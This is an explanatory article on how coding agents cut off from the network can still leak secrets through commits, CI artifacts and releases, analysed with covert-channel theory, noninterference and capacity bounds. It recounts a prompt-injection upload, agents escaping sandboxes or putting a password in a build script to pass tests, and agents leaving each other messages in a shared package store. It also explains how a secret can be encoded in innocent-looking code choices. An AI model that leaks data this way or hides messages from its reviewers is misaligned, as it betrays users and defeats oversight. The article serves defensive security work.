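# Hidden data leaks in commits and artifacts written by coding agents

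## How can data leave when an agent has no network access?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and writes code over many steps with little human direction. Companies often run these agents on machines that also hold passwords and private code, so many cut the agent's commands off from the network. That blocks the direct routes out, but people still pass the agent's finished code on to colleagues, build machines and customers who are online. Security engineers call any way for data to leave a restricted environment *egress*, and they call it *exfiltration* when data reaches someone who is not authorised to have it. Finished code is therefore a form of egress too, and blocking it would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

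### The agent, its harness and its sandbox

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these tool calls, and the main product is often the code on the machine rather than the final message.

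A coding agent's commands run in a sandbox, which limits the files they can change and what they can connect to. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a page of developer documentation, separates the harness, which runs the model and the tool loop, from the environment where commands run, which may be a remote sandbox, a container or the developer's own laptop. "No network access" usually applies only to the commands. The harness still has to connect to the model, and whatever a command prints goes into the next prompt, which is sent to the company that runs the model. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in command tool, and Bolin points out that tools the user adds from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

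OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's defaults. On a developer's machine, Codex's commands have no network access and can normally write only inside the current project. The cloud version goes online during a setup phase to install software, then runs the agent offline. A secret here is a password, key, token or any other data that must not leave. OpenAI makes the secrets a customer has configured available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This is a good precaution, but it doesn't protect secrets stored in the project's own files.

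Suppose a small company develops a booking program in a public repository, a project folder with the full history of its changes. One developer's copy also contains a settings file with the password to the company's database. Git, the program that records the history, ignores this file, so the password has never left the developer's laptop. The developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how the program displays dates. The agent runs in a sandbox with no network access, but it can read the settings file like any other file in the folder.

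### From the sandbox to the pull request

The agent edits two files, and the changes become a commit, a recorded set of changes with a message, an author and a time. Codex's default sandbox makes the folder that holds Git's history read-only, so recording a commit needs a permission that the sandbox does not give. According to documentation from GitHub, the code-hosting company, its Copilot cloud agent cannot run Git's upload command directly and can only make simple pushes to a single branch, or line of development. In both cases, a trusted component carries the data across the boundary, and the agent never opens a connection of its own.

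The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls a related weakness a "trust handoff", according to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access*. In several attacks of this kind, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote files or settings there, and a trusted program outside then acted on them with greater privileges. A commit is the most routine example of such a handoff.

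Many sandboxes also have exceptions to the network ban. According to GitHub, the firewall around Copilot's agent always allows the hosts that the agent uses to interact with GitHub and, by default, a list of sites for downloading dependencies, the packages by other people on which a program relies. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that used such an exception. A file in the workspace of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them and uploaded other files to an attacker's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own address, which the product has to reach to work, so the destination check allowed it. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting access to every function available there, and it changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the sandbox's own session token. A sandbox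 with no connection at all would have stopped that upload, but the agent could still have put the data in a commit.

The commit first leaves the agent's environment in a pull request, a proposed set of commits that others may review before someone merges it into the main code. Because the booking program's repository is public, anyone on the internet can read the pull request's title, description and every changed line as soon as it opens. In a private repository, the readers are colleagues and any connected services with access. Readers can copy what the pull request contains without running any of its code.

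GitHub applies several controls at this step. Copilot's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who asked for the work cannot approve it either. The agent's commits are signed and link to the session log. GitHub also runs secret scanning, which searches for strings that look like passwords, keys or tokens, and the agent tries to fix what the scan finds before it completes the pull request. Most of these controls govern what gets into the product. Review before merging happens too late to keep a password off a public page, and only the scan might catch it in time.

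### From the build machine to the user

A pull request can trigger continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the proposed change, often on a machine with access to the network and to secrets. The machine fetches the commit, installs the dependencies it lists and runs its build scripts and tests. Code written in a sandbox with no network access can therefore run on a machine that has it. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in a March roadmap for GitHub Actions, its CI service, that the machines it hosts run untrusted code, handle sensitive credentials and place no restriction on outbound traffic. It planned to preview a firewall for them within six to nine months. GitHub Actions runs 71 million jobs a day, according to a GitHub figure cited in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026).

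How much data such a job can leak depends on what triggered it. When a pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository, the ordinary trigger supplies a read-only token and no secrets. Houwing explains that GitHub added a second trigger in 2020 so that maintainers could label and comment on these pull requests automatically, and that this trigger supplies write access and secrets. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that, after a series of attacks, GitHub announced it would block the second trigger by default from 2 November 2026.

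Copilot's agent works on a branch of the repository itself, so the rule for forks does not apply. GitHub instead treats the agent like an outside contributor, and no CI job runs on its changes until a person with write access clicks a button to approve it. Waiting for approval slows the work down, and GitHub lets repository administrators turn off this requirement, which is on by default (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

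This gate matters because code that the agent wrote may later run on a CI machine alongside secrets the agent has never seen. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* states that the agent receives only the secrets placed in its own environment and none of the repository's other CI secrets. People can often view CI logs and download CI artifacts too. An artifact is any file that development work produces, such as a package, a program image, a log or a lockfile (the exact list of dependency versions). Houwing recounts that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found access tokens in the build artifacts of projects owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

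Once somebody merges the date fix, the company publishes a new release to a package registry, from which other developers' machines download software automatically. Of all the places on the route, a public registry reaches the most people, and withdrawing a bad release does not remove copies already downloaded. The registry can distribute a package without running it, so the main control at this point is over who may publish. GitHub also operates npm, the main registry for JavaScript. From about January 2027, publishing tokens that skip the second login factor will no longer be able to publish directly, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). They will be able to stage a release, which becomes public only after a human approves it. Some releases also come with provenance, a signed record of which source and which build process produced an artifact.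 Provenance could tie the booking program's new release to the agent's commit, but it would not show whether that commit contained anything it should not.

When the code runs again on the user's computer, it has access to the user's files and network connection. Some of it may run before the user even starts the program. GitHub (2026) reported in October, when it introduced a firewall that inspects package downloads, that a growing number of attacks collect credentials during package installation, on both CI machines and developers' workstations. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs the installation scripts of dependencies only if the user allows them, but any unwanted behavior in a package's main code will still occur once the program starts.

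### What a leak needs

A leak requires a sender with access to a secret, a carrier (ordinary output that contains the data and that the rules allow out), and a receiver who can observe the carrier. In the example, the agent can read the password, the commit is allowed out, and the public can read the commit. Removing any one of these parts prevents the leak. An agent that cannot open the settings file has no password to send. If the company discards the commit, nothing carries the password out, and if the repository is private, outsiders at least cannot see the commit there.

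Cutting an agent's network access removes one set of channels for leaking data, but the agent can still read the same data as before. Someone outside can also collect leaked data almost as easily, because they don't need a connection to the agent and can read it on a public page a week later.

Data can also leak without an accomplice to receive it. If the password appears in a changed line, any stranger who reads that line can obtain it, and so can a program that searches public code for credentials.

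### Plain, disguised and deferred leaks

In the simplest leak, the agent copies a secret such as a password in plain text into a test file, comment or error log, and it leaves with the commit. Secret scanning is meant to catch this, but it detects tokens with a recognisable format more reliably than passwords that look like ordinary words.

A secret can also be hidden in the way a commit is written. Programmers can write the same date fix in many ways that all work, and a sender could choose among them to encode a database password. A reviewer would see a correct fix, while a receiver who knew what to look for could recover information about the password. These incidental choices form a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. Some security writers call data hidden inside a legitimate file *steganography* and keep "covert channel" for indirect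 signals such as the load on a shared computer, but the problem is much the same for someone guarding a repository. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, measured in bits per use or per second. A database password is short, so a small capacity may be enough to leak it. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the 1970s and have rarely found a way to close one completely.

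In the third form, the commit contains no secret, only code that sends data when it later runs somewhere else. For example, an agent might add an innocent-looking error reporter that attaches the program's full settings to every crash report. The reporter can't send anything out of the sandbox, but on the company's server the same program runs with the real database password, and the first crash sends that password to whatever service collects the reports. The running program is the sender, its network traffic is the carrier, and the agent may never have read the secret. Secret scanning finds nothing in the commit, so a reviewer has to ask what the code would do with the data around it. Taint analysis is meant to answer that question by tracing whether data from a sensitive source can reach a place where it is exposed.

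Strictly speaking, only a disguised leak is a covert channel. But anyone protecting a database also has to guard against undisguised leaks, because a password written openly in a comment gives the same access as a hidden one.

### Accident, hijacking and the agent's own pursuit of its task

An agent can leak a password by accident if it prints the settings while looking for a bug and then commits the file containing the output. It can also leak one because an outsider has taken control of the agent or its inputs, usually through prompt injection, which is text planted in material that an agent reads and then obeys as an instruction. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes how the company secures agents running inside its CI service, warns that a hijacked agent could search its machine for credentials and encode them in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub's design therefore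 assumes that an agent will try to communicate over unintended channels. It keeps secrets away from the agent and holds back the agent's proposed changes until the agent has exited and they can be checked.

Finally, an agent may move data deliberately, with no attacker involved, because doing so helps with its task. If the booking program's tests fail on the CI machine because the settings file is missing there, an agent trying to pass them might put the password into the build script. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents without internet access that left messages for one another as files in a shared package store.

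Anthropic sorts the risks in a similar way, into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside, but the categories match only loosely. Its first group covers careless as well as malicious users, while an accident can equally be the model's own mistake. The group also includes an employee who deliberately tells the agent to leak data, though that leak would look much like one from a hijacked agent. If a line of code contains a password, the line alone isn't enough to determine which of these causes put it there. A disguised leak is less likely to be accidental, since a hidden message is of little use unless somebody knows how to read it.

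Anthropic argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leave it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. If the booking company moves its settings file out of the agent's reach, the agent can no longer put the password into a commit, either in plain text or disguised. The crash reporter would still work, because it gets access to the password later, on the company's own server.

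## Why can a hidden channel rarely be closed completely?

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists encountered the booking company's problem long before there were coding agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who gives data to somebody else's program could stop it from passing the data to its owner. He called the program a service and the task of restraining it the confinement problem. A customer whose service does its job badly has the wrong results as evidence and can claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

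Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are simple. The service could store the data until its owner next used the service, save them in a file that the owner can open, or send the owner a message. Others are harder to spot. Operating systems often stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it, so a program can find out whether the other one has the file open. A service can also vary the load it puts on the computer, and a program running at the same time can detect the change in speed. Lampson classed files and their locks as storage channels and reserved the name "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended for passing information at all, such as the load on the computer.

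Lampson's remaining category, the legitimate channel, is the closest to a commit. His example is the bill for a service: the service's owner has to receive a copy, and the figures on it can encode information about the customer's data. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, and thought that eliminating it would take much more.

To be confined, a service must keep no memory from one job to the next. If it also calls no other program, it cannot leak, but hardly any program can run without calling the operating system. Lampson therefore allowed calls to programs the customer trusts and required that every other program the service calls be confined too. For a coding agent, Git and the harness are trusted programs, while a tool on an outside server would need the same confinement as the agent.

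The last two rules deal with the outputs that remain. Under "masking", the customer determines everything that the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Under "enforcement", the operating system makes the service comply, for example by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Masking lets the customer determine even the bill, which companies already do whenever they send a purchase order, though Lampson admitted that the idea looks absurd at first. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the job.

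Masking doesn't work well for commits. If the booking company could work out the date fix in advance, it wouldn't need the agent. It can only dictate the parts it doesn't care about, such as the code's layout. Canonicalization does this by rewriting equivalent outputs into one standard form.

Lampson thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, but its designers would have to list and block every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. The note ends with a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

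### Storage and timing channels

The US Department of Defense later sorted channels differently in its 1983 standard for secure computers, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any channel that a process (a running program) can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a shared resource and another observes the effect on response times.

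Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives an example of a storage channel from Unix, which does not delete non-empty folders. A user who isn't allowed to see a folder's contents can try to delete it and learn from the error message that it contains something. The usual example of a timing channel is a shared processor, where one program waits longer when another is busy. Gligor sees no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels and keeps the distinction only to match the Orange Book.

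A commit is a storage channel under this definition, because the agent writes it and other people read it. Its timing could also carry a little information, but its contents can carry far more. In Lampson's scheme, the commit is a legitimate channel, like the bill. Under the Orange Book's definition, a channel is covert if it is used to transfer information in violation of the security policy, so a commit with a password hidden in it is also a covert channel.

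Commits lack several of the obstacles that slow down leaks inside a computer. Gligor calls a channel noiseless if the receiver is certain to get every symbol right, and many channels in operating systems are noisy because other programs disturb them. Git normally reproduces a file exactly. It also keeps commits in order, so the sender and receiver don't have to coordinate their timing as two running programs would. Lampson expected operating systems to block storage channels with fairly simple techniques once the channels were found. Those techniques hide the stored item from the outside reader, which a company cannot do with a commit it wants to publish.

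### What it would mean for nothing to leak

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave security engineers an exact definition of a system without leaks, called noninterference. Gligor states it for two users, *X* and *Y*, of the same machine. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs that ends with an input from *Y*, and let *Y*(*w*) be the output that *Y* then receives. Let *w*/*X* be the same sequence with all of *X*'s inputs deleted. *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if, for every such *w*,

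*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*).

This means *Y* always sees exactly what *Y* would have seen if *X* had never used the machine. The definition covers whole sequences because an input from *X* might leave the next output unchanged but alter the one after that.

Nobody can check an unlimited number of input sequences one by one, but Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984 that checking single steps is enough. If no input from *X* ever moves the machine into a state that *Y* could distinguish from the previous one, now or later, then *X* is noninterfering with *Y*. Engineers can carry out such a proof when they have a formal description of the machine's states, but a language model has no such description. Even for systems that have one, Gligor found in 1993 that no automated tools could handle those of significant size.

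The definition itself still applies to a coding agent. Let *p* stand for everything the agent receives that is not secret, including the request, the public code and the harness's instructions. Let *s* be the database password, and let *C*(*p*, *s*) be the resulting commit, with its message and other details. For an agent whose output is not random, noninterference requires that for every *p* and any two possible passwords *s* and *s*′,

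*C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *s*′).

An agent that has read the password can satisfy this condition. It may use the password to run the tests, as long as the date fix would be the same with any other password. A commit can look clean to a reviewer and still violate noninterference, because the condition compares the commits the agent would have written with different passwords, and the reviewer sees only one. The company could run the agent again with an invented password and compare the results, which is roughly how the defence called secure multi-execution works. The condition must also hold for every *p*, including requests and files in which an attacker has planted instructions.

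Noninterference also rules out some useful behaviour. Suppose the password contains an unusual character that crashes the booking program's connection code, and the agent repairs the code. Most companies would want this repair, but it leaks information, because anyone who reads the commit can guess that the password contains such a character. If the secret is private source code and the agent's job is to change that code, the commit has to depend on the secret. Noninterference is therefore a reasonable goal for a password that the task doesn't need, but it can't be achieved for the information that the task is about.

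Applying noninterference only to the agent also misses the crash reporter leak described earlier. The crash reporter's code is the same whatever the password is, so the commit that adds it satisfies noninterference. Only the running program's network traffic depends on the password, so somebody has to apply the definition to the program too.

### When the agent's output is random

A language model usually picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities that it has calculated. The same agent with the same request and the same password may therefore write two different commits, and a difference between two runs no longer proves that anything leaked. The comparison has to be between probabilities. For every possible commit *c*,

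P(*C* = *c* | *p*, *s*) = P(*C* = *c* | *p*, *s*′).

Commits can leak a password even if every commit is possible under every password, because some commits may be more likely under one password than another. Suppose an agent can write a fix in two equally good ways, and it chooses the first half the time under one password and 60% of the time under another. A reader would learn almost nothing from a single commit, but could tell the two passwords apart with some confidence from a few hundred similar ones.

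Mutual information, a measure from information theory, quantifies this dependence. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explains it as the uncertainty about a channel's input minus the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. If the password is the input and the commit is the output, their mutual information is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

The calculation has to include whatever else the receiver knows. If the sender and receiver share an encryption key, the receiver can decrypt the password, but to everyone else the encrypted text can look like the same random noise whatever the password is. A test that ignores the key would then find no dependence on the password.

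Another question is what counts as an input. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean developed a model of information flow to compare with noninterference and its extensions. McLean found it very tricky to treat causes correctly, and concluded that the programs themselves have to count as inputs to the system. For a coding agent, *p* would include the model version and the harness's instructions, since a change in either can shift the probabilities without involving a secret.

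A company could estimate some of these probabilities by running the agent many times with different invented passwords. This test can reveal whether a feature that somebody thought to measure, such as the length of the commit message, depends on the password. There are too many possible commits to compare all their probabilities, so the test cannot show that the agent leaks nothing.

### From elimination to limits

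The Orange Book was written for computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy and serve users with different clearances. It did not require these computers to be free of covert channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) summarises its requirements. At class B2, the developer had to search for storage channels and measure them, and the system had to be able to record the use of the faster ones. Class B3 extended these requirements to timing channels, and class A1, the highest, required formal methods in the search.

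The guideline on covert channels classed any channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and a computer could hardly be called secure if it leaked data as fast as it normally produced output. It treated channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, but required that systems be able to audit, where possible, any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. It tolerated slow channels because many were deeply embedded in the system's design, and slowing them further would have slowed the system for legitimate users.

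Gligor's guide to the requirements, published by the National Computer Security Center, describes three ways to handle a known channel. Designers can eliminate it, usually by giving each security level its own share of a resource. They can limit it by adding noise or delay. Or they can record its use and hope that the risk of discovery deters people. Some of these measures barely affect performance. Many systems numbered new processes consecutively, which created a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random made the channel negligible with almost no loss of speed. Other measures reduce performance much more. If two processors share a connection to memory, closing the resulting timing channel may mean leaving one of them idle whenever the waiting programs have different security levels.

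Auditing has a more basic weakness. Gligor points out that a sender can encrypt the data before leaking them, so auditors generally cannot tell from the record what has leaked. Often they cannot even distinguish a leak from innocent activity, because both can involve the same operations. A coding agent's session log has similar limits. It may show that the agent read the settings file and then chose one wording over another, but agents routinely do both for innocent reasons.

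Gligor also doubted the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second and found no specific policy that justified them. Two examples in the guide show why a single threshold doesn't work. In the first, a computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak an image in roughly 200 seconds, or 18 an hour, which is less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably catch a long leak. Gligor considered even that speed tolerable there. In the second, the secret is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, the whole key would leak in less than 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. A database password is much more like the key than the images, and it may stay valid for years.

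Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed that a channel can have a capacity of zero and still leak a short secret. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send and every later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate approaches zero over time, but the first four bits arrive after only 15 units. They proposed also judging channels by a "small message criterion", which would specify how long a leaked message may be, how accurately it may arrive and in what time. For commits, this is a better starting point than a rate per second, because the risk depends on how much of a password fits into one or a few commits.

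Proctor and Neumann argued that slow channels should almost never be tolerated, because noise and delay postpone a leak without preventing it. In their hypothetical example, a channel delivers one bit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. A spy who repeatedly receives the answer to a yes-or-no question over this channel will be 99% sure of it after about five hours. They accepted slow channels where the data soon stop being secret, or where exploiting the channel would cost more than the data are worth, but thought that most installations should have no covert channels at all.

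Proctor and Neumann also described a design with no covert channels. Each level of secrecy gets its own computer with no electronic connection to the others, and people carry data by hand from the less secret machines to the more secret ones. Proctor and Neumann called this inefficient and warned that complicated manual procedures would cause other leaks, so they looked for better designs in networks of computers that each handle a single level. Two years later, Moskowitz and Kang argued that many practical systems could never be rid of covert channels. The disagreement is largely about how much inconvenience still counts as practical. For a coding agent, the equivalent of a separate computer is a sandbox that never contained the password, which is not much of an inconvenience for a date fix.

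### Finding channels and slowing them down

A channel must be found before it can be limited. In 1983, Richard Kemmerer proposed a method for finding channels called the shared resource matrix, which Gligor's guide describes. The analyst draws a table with a row for each operation that programs can request from the system and a column for each property of a shared resource, such as whether a file is locked. Each cell records whether the operation reads the property, modifies it or both. The analyst then adds indirect readings, where an operation reads one property whose value depends on another. If a program with access to secrets can modify a property and a program without that access can read it, the property is a potential channel. The analyst discards candidates that carry nothing useful or merely duplicate a permitted path, then looks for a realistic way to exploit the rest.

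The method works on an ordinary written description of a system, but its results are only as good as that description. Gligor compared a matrix based on the manuals for a version of Unix with an automated analysis of the source code, using three properties of the file system. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one property and a third for another.

A company could draw up such a table for a coding agent, with the harness's tools as rows and everything an outsider can see as columns. The table might reveal paths that nobody had considered, such as a shared package store or a branch name. It would help less with the commit itself. If the company treats the commit as a permitted path, it counts as harmless under this method. Otherwise, the analyst learns only that the agent can write a commit and the public can read it, which was already obvious.

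The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump slows down a channel that engineers have found but cannot remove, because the system needs it to work reliably. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll database in which the hours worked are not secret but the pay is. The secret part has to read the hours before the non-secret part resets them to zero for the new week. If it confirms that it has finished, the timing of the confirmation can carry secret information. If it sends no confirmation, the reset may come too early, or the request may get lost without anyone noticing. The designers can reduce the risk by keeping old copies of the hours, but they eventually have to delete those copies.

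*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a trusted device, the Pump, that sits between a non-secret side ("Low") and a secret side ("High"). It stores each message from Low in a buffer, confirms receipt to Low and delivers the message to High separately. The Pump delays its confirmations by random amounts whose average follows High's recent response times, so when nobody is trying to leak anything, messages flow at about the speed High can handle. A malicious program on the secret side can still influence the delays, but only by changing a moving average, which takes time. Kang and Moskowitz calculated that the hidden channel's worst-case capacity never reaches zero but falls to less than 1/*n* of its value over an ordinary connection, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds.

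The Pump relies on sending only confirmations from High to Low. A confirmation has no content worth keeping, so the device can control everything about it except a little of its timing. An agent that has read the password is on the secret side, and its commit carries content that people want to the public side. Kang and Moskowitz call a transfer in that direction "downgrading" and leave it out of their design. Delaying commits by random amounts would obscure their timing but leave any data hidden in their text intact.

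### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a model in which a secret message is hidden inside permitted content. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read everything and it looks innocent. He allows the letters because he hopes to trick the prisoners with a forged or altered one. The prisoners accept his terms and try to hide their plan inside harmless-looking letters. Simmons called this hidden path a subliminal channel.

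Later writers distinguish a passive warden, who only reads the messages and decides whether to deliver them, from an active warden, who may change them. A reviewer who approves or rejects a pull request is a passive warden. Cryptographers have proved that if one-way functions exist, prisoners who share a key can hide messages that no passive warden with realistic computing power can distinguish from ordinary ones. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography relies on them. The proof also assumes that the prisoners can produce ordinary messages at will. A coding agent can produce ordinary code, but that doesn't mean today's agents could hide data this well.

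An active warden has better prospects because it can destroy hidden information by altering a message, without detecting the information first. During the Second World War, American postal censors deleted the rows of X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in the mail, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?", suggesting that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

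The telegram also shows the limits of altering messages. The censor had to preserve the news of the death, or the telegram would have been useless to an honest family, so any information in the news itself would have survived. Similarly, software that reformats an agent's code has to preserve what the code does. It can remove a signal in the spacing, but if two sensible designs for the date fix behave differently in some rare case, the agent's choice between them will survive the reformatting.

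Unlike the warden, who doesn't know the escape plan, the booking company knows its own password and can search every commit for it. This stops an agent from copying the password in plain text, and perhaps in a few obvious disguises, but the company couldn't recognise an encrypted copy without the shared key.

### Does a code repository resemble an operating system?

Most of this theory concerns computers that the US military used decades ago. Gligor's guide covers systems built to meet the upper classes of the Orange Book. It does not explicitly address networks or distributed databases, although Gligor thought they raised similar issues. Its numbers don't apply to software repositories, and some of its assumptions don't hold there either.

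The assumption that the program handling the secret is untrustworthy still holds for coding agents. The Orange Book covers Trojan horses, programs with a hidden malicious function, because nobody could verify every application on a large computer. Nobody can verify a language model either, and an attacker who didn't write the model can still change what it does by planting text for it to read.

It is less certain that the sender and receiver have agreed on a method beforehand. In the classic cases, the attacker controls a program on each side and designs them to work together. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent can supply the method along with the instructions. The theory of covert channels barely covers leaks that happen by accident or in pursuit of a task, which normally involve no such agreement.

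Gligor adds that covert channels matter only under a mandatory policy, meaning rules that a program acting for a user cannot waive. Many companies overlook this condition. A program that can put the data in a file others may read does not need a hidden channel. Many coding agents can do this, since nothing reliably prevents them from writing a password into a comment. The company has to deal with open copying first, and the theory describes the leaks that remain.

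Methods for handling hidden channels in operating systems don't work well for commits and other artifacts. An operating system has a fixed list of operations, but a commit is free text, so nobody can list all its properties in a matrix. Limits in bits per second don't suit a page that stays online for years. Artifacts are also mostly free of the noise from other programs that disrupts many of the older channels.

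Noninterference and the prisoners' problem transfer much better, because noninterference requires only inputs and outputs, and the prisoners' problem requires only messages that somebody inspects. Defenders of a repository also have more time than the designers of operating systems had. An operating system has to answer frequent requests within a fraction of a second, because delays annoy its users. A date fix can wait an hour while the company rewrites it into a standard form or reruns the agent in a sandbox with a fake password.

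## How much could a commit carry?

Information theory sets a ceiling on how much an agent's choice among versions of the date fix can reveal about the database password. Moskowitz and Kang use Claude Shannon's definition of capacity, which for a channel whose uses are independent of one another is

capacity = max *I*(*X*; *Y*) = max [*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)].

*X* is what the sender puts into the channel in one use, and *Y* is what the receiver gets out. For a commit, *X* is the version of the fix that the agent writes and *Y* is the version that outsiders see. *H*(*X*), the entropy of *X*, measures how uncertain the receiver is about *X* beforehand:

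*H*(*X*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all the versions *x* that the agent might write and *P*(*x*) is the probability that it writes *x*. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left once the receiver has seen *Y*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the mutual information of *X* and *Y*. The sender cannot change the noise in the channel but can choose how often to use each version, so "max" means the mutual information under the best such choice.

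If Git delivers the commit exactly as the agent wrote it, the public version fully reveals the agent's choice, so *H*(*X* | *Y*) is zero. The capacity is zero if a colleague discards the agent's version and writes the fix from scratch, because the public version then reveals nothing about the agent's and *H*(*X* | *Y*) equals *H*(*X*).

### Counting the acceptable versions

Suppose a reviewer would accept any of *N* versions of the fix. The choice among them conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. The information conveyed is the entropy of the choice minus the uncertainty that remains after the receiver sees the commit. The entropy is highest when all *N* versions are equally likely, when it equals log₂ *N*, and the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. This limit holds however the sender and receiver use the versions, including by methods nobody has thought of yet.

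With *N* = 2²⁰, or about a million versions, one commit conveys at most 20 bits. A small fix can have that many versions if it involves twenty independent choices between two options, since each choice doubles the number. A 256-bit encryption key then needs at least 13 commits, because 12 can carry only 240 bits. If the database password is 12 random characters from the 94 on an ordinary keyboard, it amounts to about 79 bits and needs at least four commits.

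An attacker may not need the whole secret, since each leaked bit halves the number of candidates left to try. People often choose passwords that are easier to guess than random ones. If the company's password is on an attacker's list of the million most common, 20 bits are enough to identify it, and a single commit could carry them.

*N* depends on the reviewer as much as on the code. A reviewer who never opens a one-kilobyte file in the commit would accept any of 2⁸¹⁹² versions of it, which raises the limit to 8,192 bits. A tool that rewrites the million versions into 16 standard forms lowers the limit to four bits. Even with only one standard form, an agent can still leak one bit by choosing whether to submit the fix. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, accepts that one bit can always leak this way and aims only for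 a capacity too low to move a key at a useful rate.

### Why a low rate does not protect a short secret

At the Orange Book's threshold of 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in 256 seconds. Capacity per second is a poor guide for such short secrets because it is an average over messages of unlimited length. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first unit of time and only noise afterwards. Like their ever-slower channel described earlier, it has zero capacity, but it could leak a 79-bit password in that first unit. An agent that a company uses for only one commit is a similar case.

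Their small message criterion, which sets limits on length, accuracy and time, is meant for such cases. They proposed no standard values and expected designers to tighten the criterion for more sensitive data and to use it alongside capacity.

For the 256-bit key, the relevant time is how long the key stays valid. If each commit conveys at most 20 bits and the company replaces the key after every five commits, at least 156 bits remain unknown, which is far too many to guess. If it waits for 12 commits, as few as 16 bits may remain unknown, leaving about 65,000 possible keys. A company that relies on replacement therefore has to replace each key well before all of it could have leaked. Replacement doesn't help with customers' names and addresses, which stay accurate after a leak.

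*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes "fixed-source" systems, which are compromised once a small, fixed amount of information leaks, from "continuous-source" systems, which are compromised only if information leaks fast enough. A repository next to a database password is a fixed-source system.

### From a key to a model's weights

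The rate does matter for very large secrets. The largest that AI companies try to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, put the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 at two terabytes and calculated that sending them out of a data centre at one gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days.

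The table compares these weights with three smaller secrets. Two of the sizes are assumptions for illustration. The customer table holds 10,000 customers at 100 bytes each, and the source tree is a medium-sized private codebase.

| Secret | Size | Commits needed at 20 bits each | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 1 gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 13 | 4 minutes | 3 milliseconds |
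| Customer table | 1 megabyte | 400,000 | 93 days | 86 seconds |
| Source tree | 50 megabytes | 20 million | 13 years | 72 minutes |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 800 billion | 500,000 years | 2,000 days |

At a limit of one gigabyte a day, stealing the weights would take more than five years, and the company might notice the theft in that time. The same limit has no practical effect on theft of the key. To prevent it by limiting volume alone, the company would have to let out less than 32 bytes in total for as long as the key is valid, and a single line of code is often longer than that.

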